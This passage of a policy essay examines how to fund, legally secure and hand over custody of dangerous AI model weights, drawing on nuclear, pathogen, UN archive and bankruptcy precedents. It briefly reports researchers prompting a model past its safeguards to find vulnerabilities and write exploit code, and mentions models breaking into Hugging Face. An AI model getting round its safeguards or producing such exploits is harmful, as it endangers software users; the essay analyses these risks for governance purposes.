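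Wages cause a similar problem because they make up most of the budget and tend to rise faster than prices over the long run. If the cost of custody grows by *g* a year after inflation, the formula becomes *C* ÷ (*r* − *g*). With a 3 per cent return and 1 per cent growth in costs, the permanent fund has to be $100 million instead of $67 million. If the return were also 1 per cent, no sum would be enough. The custodian should therefore recalculate the cost regularly, just as the NRC requires nuclear reactor owners to update their estimates of decommissioning costs every year.

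Few models would need close to $200 million, because outsiders will probably match them long before the first decade of custody is over. Suppose a custodian pays for the full guard for five years, then keeps a few offline copies for research at $50,000 a year indefinitely. At a 1 per cent return, it needs $9.7 million now for the first stage and about $4.8 million for the second, or roughly $14.5 million in total. A large endowment makes more sense for hazardous measurements that nobody can reproduce for decades.

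The founder should first set aside the cost of destroying the artefact. Otherwise a fund that performs badly could run out while the artefact still exists, leaving nobody with the money to guard or destroy it. A trustee with a separate reserve can order the artefact's destruction when the main fund falls below, say, two years of custody costs.

### How secure the developers' income is

Anthropic could easily pay for all of this at present. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which describes the amended filing the company published on 2 November, reports revenue of $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $200 million in about 26 hours.

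Anthropic's financial position over the next year also looks strong. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at about $132 billion, nearly twice the $70 billion of commitments due within 12 months. Most of the quarter's $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge that arose because the company's convertible notes had become more valuable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the blog thezvi, argues that the business is profitable and has spent very little of the $141 billion it has raised.

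It is less certain that Anthropic could pay for custody for thirty years. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes possible payments of $150 billion to $175 billion that this total excludes. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing at short notice. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thought it might return to profit for a quarter or two and then start losing money again.

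Revenue that grows this fast can absorb such commitments, but it depends on a constant supply of new models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of revenue in a recent quarter. Prices are also falling quickly, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September. Money to guard a ten-year-old model would therefore have to come from sales of products that do not exist yet. If one generation of models sold badly, the company would still owe its suppliers for computing, and a repository that earned nothing would be an obvious place to cut spending.

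No AI developer appears to have announced a fund for guarding its models after it shuts down. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights does not include funding for this. A developer could pay into an endowment each time it decided to withhold a model, while the model's successors were selling well. It would also have to give up control of the money, because a company running out of cash will spend any money it controls, and its creditors will claim the rest.

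## The legal basis of custody and how it changes

The artefact needs legal protection as much as the money set aside to guard it does. A custodian holds the artefact under a promise, a contract, a licence or a law. How long custody can last depends partly on who can end that arrangement and how fast.

### Promises, contracts and laws

A voluntary promise is the easiest to end. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to preserve model weights at any time by publishing a new policy. A joint promise is even easier to end, because any one party can undo it. In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results on nuclear fission, for fear that Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, attributes the failure of this first attempt to poor communication, mainly with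 Frédéric Joliot's group in France, and to disagreement among the American scientists.

Szilard kept pressing, and in 1940 scientists began withholding papers. From June that year, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed work on fission before publication. It sent sensitive papers to only a few researchers and arranged for the papers to be published later with their original dates, so that the authors kept the credit. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had got this measurement wrong, ruled graphite out and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The secrecy may therefore have hindered German reactor work, but the physicists had a common enemy and lost no sales by delaying publication. AI developers who compete for customers have much less reason to keep such an agreement.

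If one party breaks a contract, the other can sue. But a court usually awards money after the harm, and money does not bring back a copied file, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights shows. A government licence is stronger because holding the artefact without one is illegal, though a regulator can often suspend the licence immediately. A statute normally lasts until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. States can leave a treaty, usually after giving notice.

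| Footing | Example | Who can end it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Anthropic's promise to preserve weights | The custodian | Immediately |
| Contract | Meta's terms for using LLaMA | Either party, as the terms allow | Often weeks or months |
| Government licence | US registration to hold dangerous pathogens | The regulator | Immediately, by suspending it |
| Statute | US Atomic Energy Act | The legislature or the courts | Usually years |
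| Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Each member state, for itself | Three months |

Statutes are less stable in practice than they appear in the table. A statute's wording can stay the same for decades while officials find new uses for the powers it gives them, and a new use can take effect within hours.

### Nuclear secrecy

The strictest American law on dangerous information dates from 1946, when Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act. Congress replaced the act with a revised version in 1954. eCFR's *Title 10* currently defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

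Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that anything fitting the definition is restricted from the moment someone produces it. This applies even to a private researcher whose work the government neither owns nor controls. According to Quist, the first draft of the law would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Congress abandoned the distinction because the line was too hard to draw. Lawmakers would have the same difficulty with AI, where a few lines of code can be both a scientific result and part of a dangerous system.

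New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data stays restricted until the Energy Department's director of classification rules on it. Restricted Data has no expiry date, whereas most other classified documents come up for automatic declassification after 25 years. The rules also bind a person's legal successors, so a company that takes over a nuclear contractor inherits its duties. An AI law could bind successors in the same way with one sentence.

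The secrecy is harder to enforce than to declare. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat limits on AI, notes that prosecutors may have to reveal more secrets at a trial over a leak. Officials therefore often prefer internal discipline to prosecution.

### The Iraqi documents website

Automatic secrecy also depends on someone recognising what a document contains. By 2006 the US government held millions of pages from Saddam Hussein's Iraq, mostly in Arabic. Peter Hoekstra and Pat Roberts, the Republican chairmen of the two congressional intelligence committees, pressed for publication, saying the volume had overwhelmed the intelligence agencies. *Website said to have A-bomb directions* (Los Angeles Times, 2006) reports that congressional Republicans hoped the public would find evidence of how dangerous Saddam had been before the 2003 invasion.

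In March 2006 the office of John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, began posting the documents on a public website. According to CBS News' *U.S. Reportedly Put Key Nuke Data Online*, Andrew Card, who was White House chief of staff at the time, later said Negroponte had warned that officials did not know what the documents contained. That autumn the site carried about a dozen documents with charts, equations and long accounts of bomb building, including details of firing circuits and the radioactive cores of weapons. Nuclear experts told the *New York Times* that these documents went beyond what was already public. Negroponte's office closed the site in early November, after the newspaper asked about it.

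The harm is disputed. Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* argues that the basics of weapon design had been public for decades and that similar complaints about earlier publications dated back to the 1940s. A senior official compared the documents to a road map that helps only someone who already has a car. This is limited reassurance, because a state with a secret weapons programme already has the means to use them.

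Whichever side is right about the harm, the government already had a law that could cover the documents. The definition of Restricted Data has no exception for foreign work, so if the experts were right, some of the pages were probably restricted when officials posted them. According to the Federation, reviewers had already cleared the documents for release. The reviewers had to check an enormous collection in a foreign language while politicians pushed for quick publication. A custodian of a large scientific archive could make the same mistake, because even when a law restricts information automatically, people need time and knowledge to apply it.

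### Licences for dangerous pathogens

Congress passed the current American statute on select agents in 2002, after the anthrax letters of the previous year. The rules rely on a published list instead of a broad definition. The government must review the list at least every two years and can add or remove organisms, so nobody has to predict what will still be dangerous in thirty years. A laboratory's registration lasts up to three years. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and regulators must approve transfers in advance.

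The rules for suspending a registration are especially useful for custody because the laboratory must stop using the agent at once but still keep it secure and follow the government's instructions for disposing of it.

These rules apply to organisms, toxins and some genetic material, but not to a computer file containing a virus's sequence. The proposed tiers for hazardous biological data would therefore need their own legal basis.

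### What AI laws require for weights

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable general-purpose models against theft. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice or, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by other methods. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

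The code sets no fixed number of years for custody. Its sixth commitment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, requires a signatory to protect a model throughout its life, until the signatory makes the weights publicly downloadable or securely deletes them. A company that retires a model but keeps the weights for research must therefore continue to protect them.

The duty can also lapse without any decision by the company. A model is exempt if a more capable model has publicly downloadable weights. Open-weight models have recently been only four to ten months behind, so many models could become exempt within a year. The exemption depends on general capability rather than on dangerous capabilities specifically, so a company should still check those before it relaxes its security.

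A company might also try to avoid the cost of guarding a dangerous model by publishing it. The code partly prevents this, because signatories must first decide whether the risks of making a model available are acceptable. The Act's duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover models that a company uses only internally.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, including how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The Act makes these voluntary promises legally binding, but a developer can still lower its standards by publishing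 a new version of the framework with its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The California law is weak on theft. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. A state that secretly copied a model might therefore cause no reportable incident. More efficient training methods could also bring a dangerous model below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

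New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state specifies how long developers must guard weights or who takes custody of them if a developer closes.

### Whether the US Constitution allows stricter rules

A stricter American law would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher conclude that the amendment likely protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. They rely mainly on a case from the 1990s, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Judges treated the source code, which programmers read and discuss, as a form of speech. The appeal court did not extend this to object code, the version meant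 only for a machine.

Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one or uses them to explain an idea. They also give the counterargument that a language model's function is to produce language, so it is hard to separate what the weights do from what they help people express. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so their conclusion is a prediction.

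Even if courts treated weights as speech, they could still uphold a licensing system. It would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify any refusal. Courts have often upheld limits on software because of what the software does. In one case, a judge upheld an indictment for illegally exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactions.

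Secrecy orders against research face a much harder test. The government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It met that test in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. The court order could not stop other people from working out the same information.

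Mark and Scher doubted in September 2025 that the government could show such damage from AI, which had not yet caused any comparable destruction. A judge might find the danger more concrete after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though one cyberattack does far less damage than a hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher also argued that an agency would need new authority from Congress to restrict models on a large scale, but less than a year later the government imposed a worldwide restriction under existing law.

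### The June 2026 export order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show advanced models to the government before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the review was voluntary and could take up to 30 days, and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

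At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main demand, which was that the company obtain a licence, "until further notice", before exporting either model to any destination or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

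The letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees because of a rule on "deemed exports". American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Letting a Canadian engineer use a controlled model in San Francisco is therefore legally similar to sending it to Canada. The rule normally exempts permanent residents, but has no exception for a company's own staff.

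Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available. Company representatives then met online with officials, and its technical staff visited the Commerce Department on the Monday.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic from the licence requirement. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes that letter. The restrictions had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored access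 on 1 July.

### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a product that had not been subject to export controls.

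Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The second concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. The firm finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual support, but it finds no precedent for extending that ground to foreign persons from every country.

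Under the letter, using a model over the internet also counted as an export, even though the weights never left Anthropic's servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it did not yet have that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, while Anthropic negotiated.

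Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a series of such orders can function as a rule before anyone has written one. The immediate problem for a custodian is that it cannot plan for a legal requirement that arrives with little warning.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick did not explain in the first letter why the restrictions were necessary. When he lifted them, he wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). According to Hoefer, one news account said officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might reproduce its abilities. That account had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

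In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless makes a fuller case for the government than Lutnick did. Loveless argues that if officials believe foreigners may be about to obtain dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards, because a suspension can be reversed and an export can't.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, so the same standard would halt almost every new release. It also objected to the procedure. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical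 facts.

Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing.

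These were Anthropic's own tests, but the method is simple enough for government experts to repeat in a few days. A brief suspension while they did so would have been defensible. Eighteen days is harder to justify on the published evidence, though officials may have had other evidence they kept secret. The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Staff who build and test a model can often use it without the public safeguards, so they did not need Amazon's bypass.

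### When an order bars the people who guard the weights

Under the first letter, a foreign engineer who looked after the weights, encryption keys or monitoring system would have needed a licence for any task that gave access to the models. Lutnick made no exception for security work. Neither side reported a security lapse during the 18 days, but the order could have removed some of the people best able to prevent one while the models were in the news.

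The partial exemption of 26 June shows how poorly the order suited model weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, yet for four days, on paper, a foreign employee could work with them as part of Mythos 5 but still needed a licence to work with them as part of Fable 5.

A similar order could make an encrypted model unreadable. Suppose a custodian divides the key among seven people, any three of whom can rebuild it, and five are foreign nationals. If an order bars those five, only two holders remain and nobody can lawfully open the file. The custodian should choose the holders so that at least three would remain after an order barring foreign nationals. It should also verify the citizenship of everyone with access before any order arrives. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the suspension so it could collect this information.

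A custodian could ask the government for a standing licence that lets named security staff continue their work during any suspension. Officials have good reason to agree, because they also want someone to guard the weights. Congress could make such a licence automatic by copying the select agent rules, under which a laboratory that loses permission to use a pathogen must still protect it.

### When one duty requires deletion and another forbids it

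A custodian can also receive two lawful instructions that conflict. OpenAI had told ChatGPT users that it would normally erase deleted conversations within 30 days. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing copyright claims by the *New York Times* and others ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, but it had to keep storing new conversations until late September.

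Regulators can also require a developer to delete its models. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed using customers' pictures. A developer that had promised to preserve every model would have to break that promise if it received a similar order.

The hardest case would involve a model that had already hurt someone. Suppose a developer's safety plan requires it to delete a model within two days of finding that the model can help design a dangerous pathogen, and victims of an earlier incident involving that model are preparing to sue. American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even before a judge orders it. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. The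 company's lawyers would probably tell the engineers to stop the deletion.

Keeping the weights as evidence puts people outside the case at risk. With the earlier illustrative figures of a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of escape and $20 billion of harm, a four-year lawsuit adds $400 million of expected harm. If outsiders would publish an equivalent model after six months, the expected harm falls to about $50 million, because a later escape would add little harm. A judge deciding whether to preserve a model would therefore need an estimate of how soon others could re-create it.

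The court can preserve the model as evidence without leaving it ready to use. The developer could delete every copy but one, encrypt that copy and store it offline, and divide the key among the court, the company and an independent laboratory so that none of them could open it alone. Experts for both sides could agree on tests, run them under supervision and keep the results. The judge could also set a date for deleting the last copy and decide who must pay to guard it until then.

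A plan that allows two days for deletion leaves almost no time to arrange all of this. A legislature could help by stating which duty takes priority and letting a judge decide urgent cases in private within hours. Until one does, a developer should specify in its deletion plan who will contact the court and how staff will secure the weights while the judge decides.

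## Handing over when the custodian closes

A judge can order a developer to guard a model only while the developer exists. If custodians close as often as listed companies do, about one in fifteen will close each year. The survival calculation showed that long custody depends mainly on whether those closures end in a sound handover. Few institutions have planned a handover in as much detail as the United Nations did in 2007, when it closed its weapons inspectorate for Iraq.

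### The Iraq inspectors' archive

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced an earlier inspectorate, UNSCOM, in December 1999. It checked whether Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its inspectors left Iraq just before the American-led invasion of March 2003 and never went back. On 29 June 2007 the Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining, and asked the Secretary-General to keep sensitive weapons information under strict control.

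According to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC*, 14 employees stayed to archive the records and deal with missile engines, artillery shells and bombs. Ewen Buchanan, UNMOVIC's spokesperson, said that most of the documents were "sprinkled in some way" with sensitive information, so the staff could not just separate out the sensitive documents and publish the rest. The archive also named people, companies and countries that had supplied Iraq, according to Security Council Report, a non-profit that follows the Council's work. Those names will matter less as the people die and the companies close, but a method for making a nerve agent may stay dangerous much longer.

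The Secretary-General reported in September 2007 that UNMOVIC's archive held about 8,500 folders in more than 1,200 boxes. UNMOVIC officially closed on 29 February 2008, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10*. If all 14 employees worked on the archive until then, they had roughly two person-days for each box. A bankrupt company rarely keeps 14 knowledgeable people for eight months to sort its files.

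The UN Security Council settled the access rules before the closure. In the *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007), its members suggested keeping confidential records closed for 30 years and strictly confidential ones for 60, both counted from 1 March 2008. These periods would end in 2038 and 2068, so a strictly confidential paper from 1991 would be at least 77 years old before it could be considered for release.

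Even then, no record opens automatically. The Secretary-General reviews the sealed material every five years and consults any country that supplied it in confidence. If he or she recommends release, the recommendation passes unless a Council member objects. One member can therefore keep a file closed indefinitely, much as a minority can delay the destruction of smallpox virus. For weapons designs this is probably the right default, because nobody can take back a published file.

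Some outsiders may need the records sooner. The IAEA, for example, might want to compare a new find with an old inspection report. The Council suggested that a three-person committee consider each request from a government or international organisation and send the Council its recommendation, again subject to objection. A custodian of AI models could use a similar committee for requests from researchers who want to study a retired model.

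UNMOVIC's money came from Iraqi oil revenue. By November 2007 the UN had returned $25.1 million to Iraq and kept $12 million for outstanding bills and the costs of closing. The Council wanted anything left over returned to Iraq too, and asked for monthly reports on the closure and quarterly reports on the spending. The $12 million paid for packing and sorting but left no fund to guard the archive until 2068, so the UN's ordinary budget has to cover that.

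The plan also kept electronic records offline, and Council members asked for a briefing on the archive's physical security. They wanted the UN to give Iraq any property that was neither sensitive nor subject to export controls, and to consult the original sellers or donors about the rest. Sorting the property this way left the successor with less to guard.

UNMOVIC's expertise was harder to pass on. Council members had discussed keeping it available, perhaps through a list of former inspectors whom the UN could call on, but their November letter did not provide for one. The inspectors did leave a written history of more than 1,000 pages. Demetrius Perricos, who was then running UNMOVIC, said they could publish it only after removing details that might help another country build weapons. Their successors inherited the full version, which partly substitutes for people who can answer questions.

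### What turned up during the packing

In August 2007, staff archiving the New York offices found two small plastic packages of liquids in sealed metal and glass containers. UN News' *UN weapons inspectors say archived vials from Iraq pose no immediate threat* reports that within a week they found an inspection report showing that UNSCOM had taken the packages from Al Muthanna, a former Iraqi chemical weapons plant, in 1996. The report's inventory listed one package as possibly containing phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, suspended in oil. The other held reference samples for calibrating laboratory equipment.

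UNMOVIC's chemists sealed the packages, locked them in a safe, tested the air and searched the rest of the office. They then arranged for American authorities to remove them. By October, Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007) was calling the episode an apparent false alarm, and a panel later judged the contents harmless.

The packages had already been handed over once, from UNSCOM to UNMOVIC in 1999. UNMOVIC inherited a report listing them but did not know they were in its own office. Such samples should have gone straight to a laboratory, and nobody at UNMOVIC could explain how they had reached New York. A successor that accepts records without checking them against what is actually in storage can therefore inherit an item without knowing it. AI developers have the same problem with old disks and cloud accounts, but a forgotten copy of a model has no hazard label to identify it.

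### The archive since 2008

The United Nations (2009) issued a bulletin on UNMOVIC's records on 31 July 2009, 17 months after the inspectorate closed. The bulletin is still listed as active. No leak from the archive is publicly known, but its 30- and 60-year seals have been in place for less than 19 years.

The successor, the UN's archives section, is now preparing to move. It closed its reading room on 1 June 2026 and does not expect to reopen it before 2028, according to the UN Archives. During the closure it answers requests from UN staff and national delegations first. *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) records that in October 2024 the UN left the Falchi Building, which had housed archives, saving $1.24 million a year. Neither source mentions UNMOVIC, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether UNMOVIC's boxes have moved or are about to.

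Moving an archive gives staff a chance to count its contents, but part of it can easily be lost. This move also comes while the UN is short of money. In September 2025 the Secretary-General proposed cutting the regular budget by 15.1 per cent and posts by 18.8 per cent for 2026. None of this suggests that anyone has mishandled the Iraq files. But less than a third of the way through the longer seal, the successor is already coping with a move and a budget cut that planners in 2007 could not have foreseen.

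Ordinary UN records usually open after 20 years, according to UN Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions*, although strictly confidential ones do not. Staff who handle thousands of routine files will be used to that rule, so the sealed boxes need labels stating that it does not apply. The UN Compensation Commission, which paid claims for losses caused by Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, told its staff to label boxes this way. The United Nations (2019) rules for the Commission's records also gave the head of the UN's legal office control of access after the Commission closed, and required restricted records of lasting value to be stored in the UN's headquarters district.

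Those rules include a disposal schedule. The archives section can dispose of most claim files seven years after the final payment, but only once the responsible official has confirmed it in writing. Without that confirmation, the section keeps the files. This default is sensible for claim files, which someone may still need and which cannot hurt the public. It would be wrong for a dangerous model, because the model would be kept, and remain dangerous, if an official forgot to reply.

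### The radiotherapy source in Goiânia

A private radiotherapy clinic in the Brazilian city of Goiânia moved to new premises around the end of 1985. It took a treatment machine containing cobalt-60 but left behind another containing caesium-137 (IAEA Bulletin, 1988). The clinic did not tell the nuclear regulator, although its licence required it to. Others then partly demolished the building with the machine still inside.

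The clinic was in dispute with others over the old site. According to later Brazilian accounts, one of its owners tried to recover the equipment in May 1987, and officials of the insurance institute that then controlled the site called the police to stop him. He reportedly warned them that they would be held responsible for what happened. Each side could argue that the other was responsible for the machine, and it became an orphaned artefact even though several people knew exactly where it was.

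On 13 September 1987 two men looking for scrap entered the building and removed the part of the machine that held the source. They took it home, broke it open and sold the pieces to a scrap dealer. The dealer noticed that the powder inside glowed blue in the dark. He invited people to see it and gave away fragments the size of rice grains. Several people soon fell ill, but their doctors did not recognise radiation sickness. About two weeks after the theft, the dealer's wife suspected the powder was the cause and took what was left to a health office by bus. A visiting physicist measured the radiation the next day.

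Four people died before the end of October, and 28 suffered radiation burns. RT Medical's *How the Goiânia Radiological Accident Happened* gives the same figures. Health workers checked about 112,000 people, many of them in a stadium, and found contamination on or in 249. Workers demolished seven houses and removed about 3,500 cubic metres of waste, although the source had contained less than 100 grams of caesium chloride.

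The foreword to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) describes the source as "not under radiation protection surveillance". For about 21 months nobody checked where it was. If the clinic had been required to confirm the location of each source once a year, and an inspector had to visit if it did not reply, the problem would probably have been discovered before the theft. Such a rule does not depend on a failing custodian announcing that it is leaving.

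The thieves wanted metal and did not know they had taken caesium. The same could happen at a bankrupt AI developer, where the chips and disks may be worth more to a second-hand dealer than the files on them. Unless the weights are encrypted and the keys are kept elsewhere, whoever buys the disks also gets the model. A stolen model can spread for months before anyone notices, whereas caesium makes people ill enough for someone to investigate.

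### Project Coast's data

South Africa's apartheid government ran a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, from 1981 until the early 1990s. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, led it. As the programme closed, the armed forces transferred its technical records to optical discs, which they kept locked under tight control. The staff were supposed to destroy the remaining papers.

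In January 1997 police arrested Basson, the former head of Project Coast, on drug charges. Investigators then found trunks of the programme's documents that he had left with an associate. The state had protected the official copy well, but Basson still had access to others. Nobody had independently confirmed that the working papers were destroyed, although Basson had the most reason to keep them and could have done so.

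Some of the programme's biological material may also have left with its staff. In 2002 Daan Goosen, a former head of its main biological laboratory, offered the US government a collection of bacteria, including a genetically altered strain. He wanted $5 million and help moving colleagues and their families to the United States, the *Washington Post* reported the following year. American officials turned him down. The laboratory had operated as a private company, so when the contracts ended, scientists lost their jobs and nobody with clear authority collected what they had kept.

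American and British officials were worried about Basson's foreign contacts, and in 1995 the post-apartheid government rehired him in the military health service, where it could keep an eye on him. Many South Africans found this hard to accept, and it did not stop him from keeping the trunks. But because a government cannot erase what someone like Basson knows, it may be safer to employ him than to dismiss him.

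A closing AI developer would have this problem with many more people, because researchers make altered copies for experiments and some know techniques that would help them build an equivalent model. The developer should collect and check researchers' devices before announcing the closure, while they still depend on it for wages and references. It should also get outsiders to test whether the unofficial copies are gone, since securing the official ones doesn't show this.

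### Moving the Russian smallpox collection

Russia's smallpox collection changed custodians in 1994 without any known escape or loss. The government moved it from the Moscow institute that had held it since Soviet times to VECTOR, in Koltsovo. Supporters of the move considered the new site more secure than a poorly funded institute in the capital. VECTOR had high-containment laboratories and staff who knew how to work with dangerous viruses, and it wanted the collection.

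These were good conditions for a handover, but the government reportedly moved the virus without first getting WHO's agreement. WHO's experts inspected VECTOR afterwards, and in 1996 the World Health Assembly named it the Russian repository. By then, refusing would have meant sending the virus back across the country, so WHO had little choice.

Outside approval also mattered because of VECTOR's history. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who had moved to the United States, said that scientists at VECTOR had already worked on smallpox as a weapon. If so, the transfer gave VECTOR an official reason to hold a virus it already had. An inspector who arrived after the move could not easily tell whether every vial on the site had come from Moscow. The overseer should have listed the vials and sealed their containers at the old site, searched the new site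 before the delivery, and checked the containers on arrival.

### What bankruptcy law does with weights

An AI developer that closes may have no parent government or UN secretariat to take over from it. When an American company files for bankruptcy, almost everything it owns becomes part of its "estate", the property available to pay its creditors. In a Chapter 7 case, a trustee takes control of the property, sells it and distributes the money. In a Chapter 11 case, the managers usually stay in charge while they reorganise the company or sell it as a working business.

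Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains how a court can let the company sell its assets "free and clear", meaning that the buyer takes them without earlier debts and claims attached. The seller usually collects bids, holds an auction and asks a judge to approve the result. Creditors normally get 21 days' notice, but a judge can shorten that. A government that learned of the sale from the court's notice could have three weeks or less to find out whether a model was dangerous.

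A bankruptcy estate gets only what the company owned. Many AI companies adapt a model that belongs to someone else, and if their licence forbids transfer, they may have little to sell. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues examine companies that adapt a licensed model and companies that only rent access to one. They deliberately exclude developers that both build and run their own models. Those developers are the most worrying case for custody because they have clearer title to their weights. The legal problems that would spoil the sale of a small company's chatbot might not delay the sale of a frontier model at all.

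Companies usually protect weights as trade secrets, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*. That protection lasts only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep the weights secret. A bankruptcy trustee therefore has a financial reason to guard them until the auction, since a leak could make them worthless. But the company may already have cut its security staff, and the auction adds to the risk because serious bidders, including some competitors, will want to examine what they are buying. A careful trustee would let bidders send test questions to the model on the developer's own machines without ever giving them the file.

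If the bankrupt company had licensed its weights, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the customer keep using them as long as it continues to pay, and Baker Donelson notes that this right generally survives a sale. A successor could therefore buy everything in the estate and still not control every copy. A bank that has accepted the weights as security for a loan may also claim them if the company stops repaying it.

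An old model may have no buyer, and a bankruptcy trustee can normally abandon property that is worth little or costs too much to keep. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic* (1986). The trustee of a bankrupt waste-oil company had abandoned a site holding contaminated oil, leaving the site without guards or a working fire-suppression system. The Court held, five to four, that a trustee cannot abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

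*Midlantic* would help with AI only if such a law existed, and a court would be unlikely to treat a company's own safety policy as one. A statute requiring continued protection for specified weights would give the judge something to enforce, but it would not provide money to pay guards if the estate had none.

### What the first cases settled

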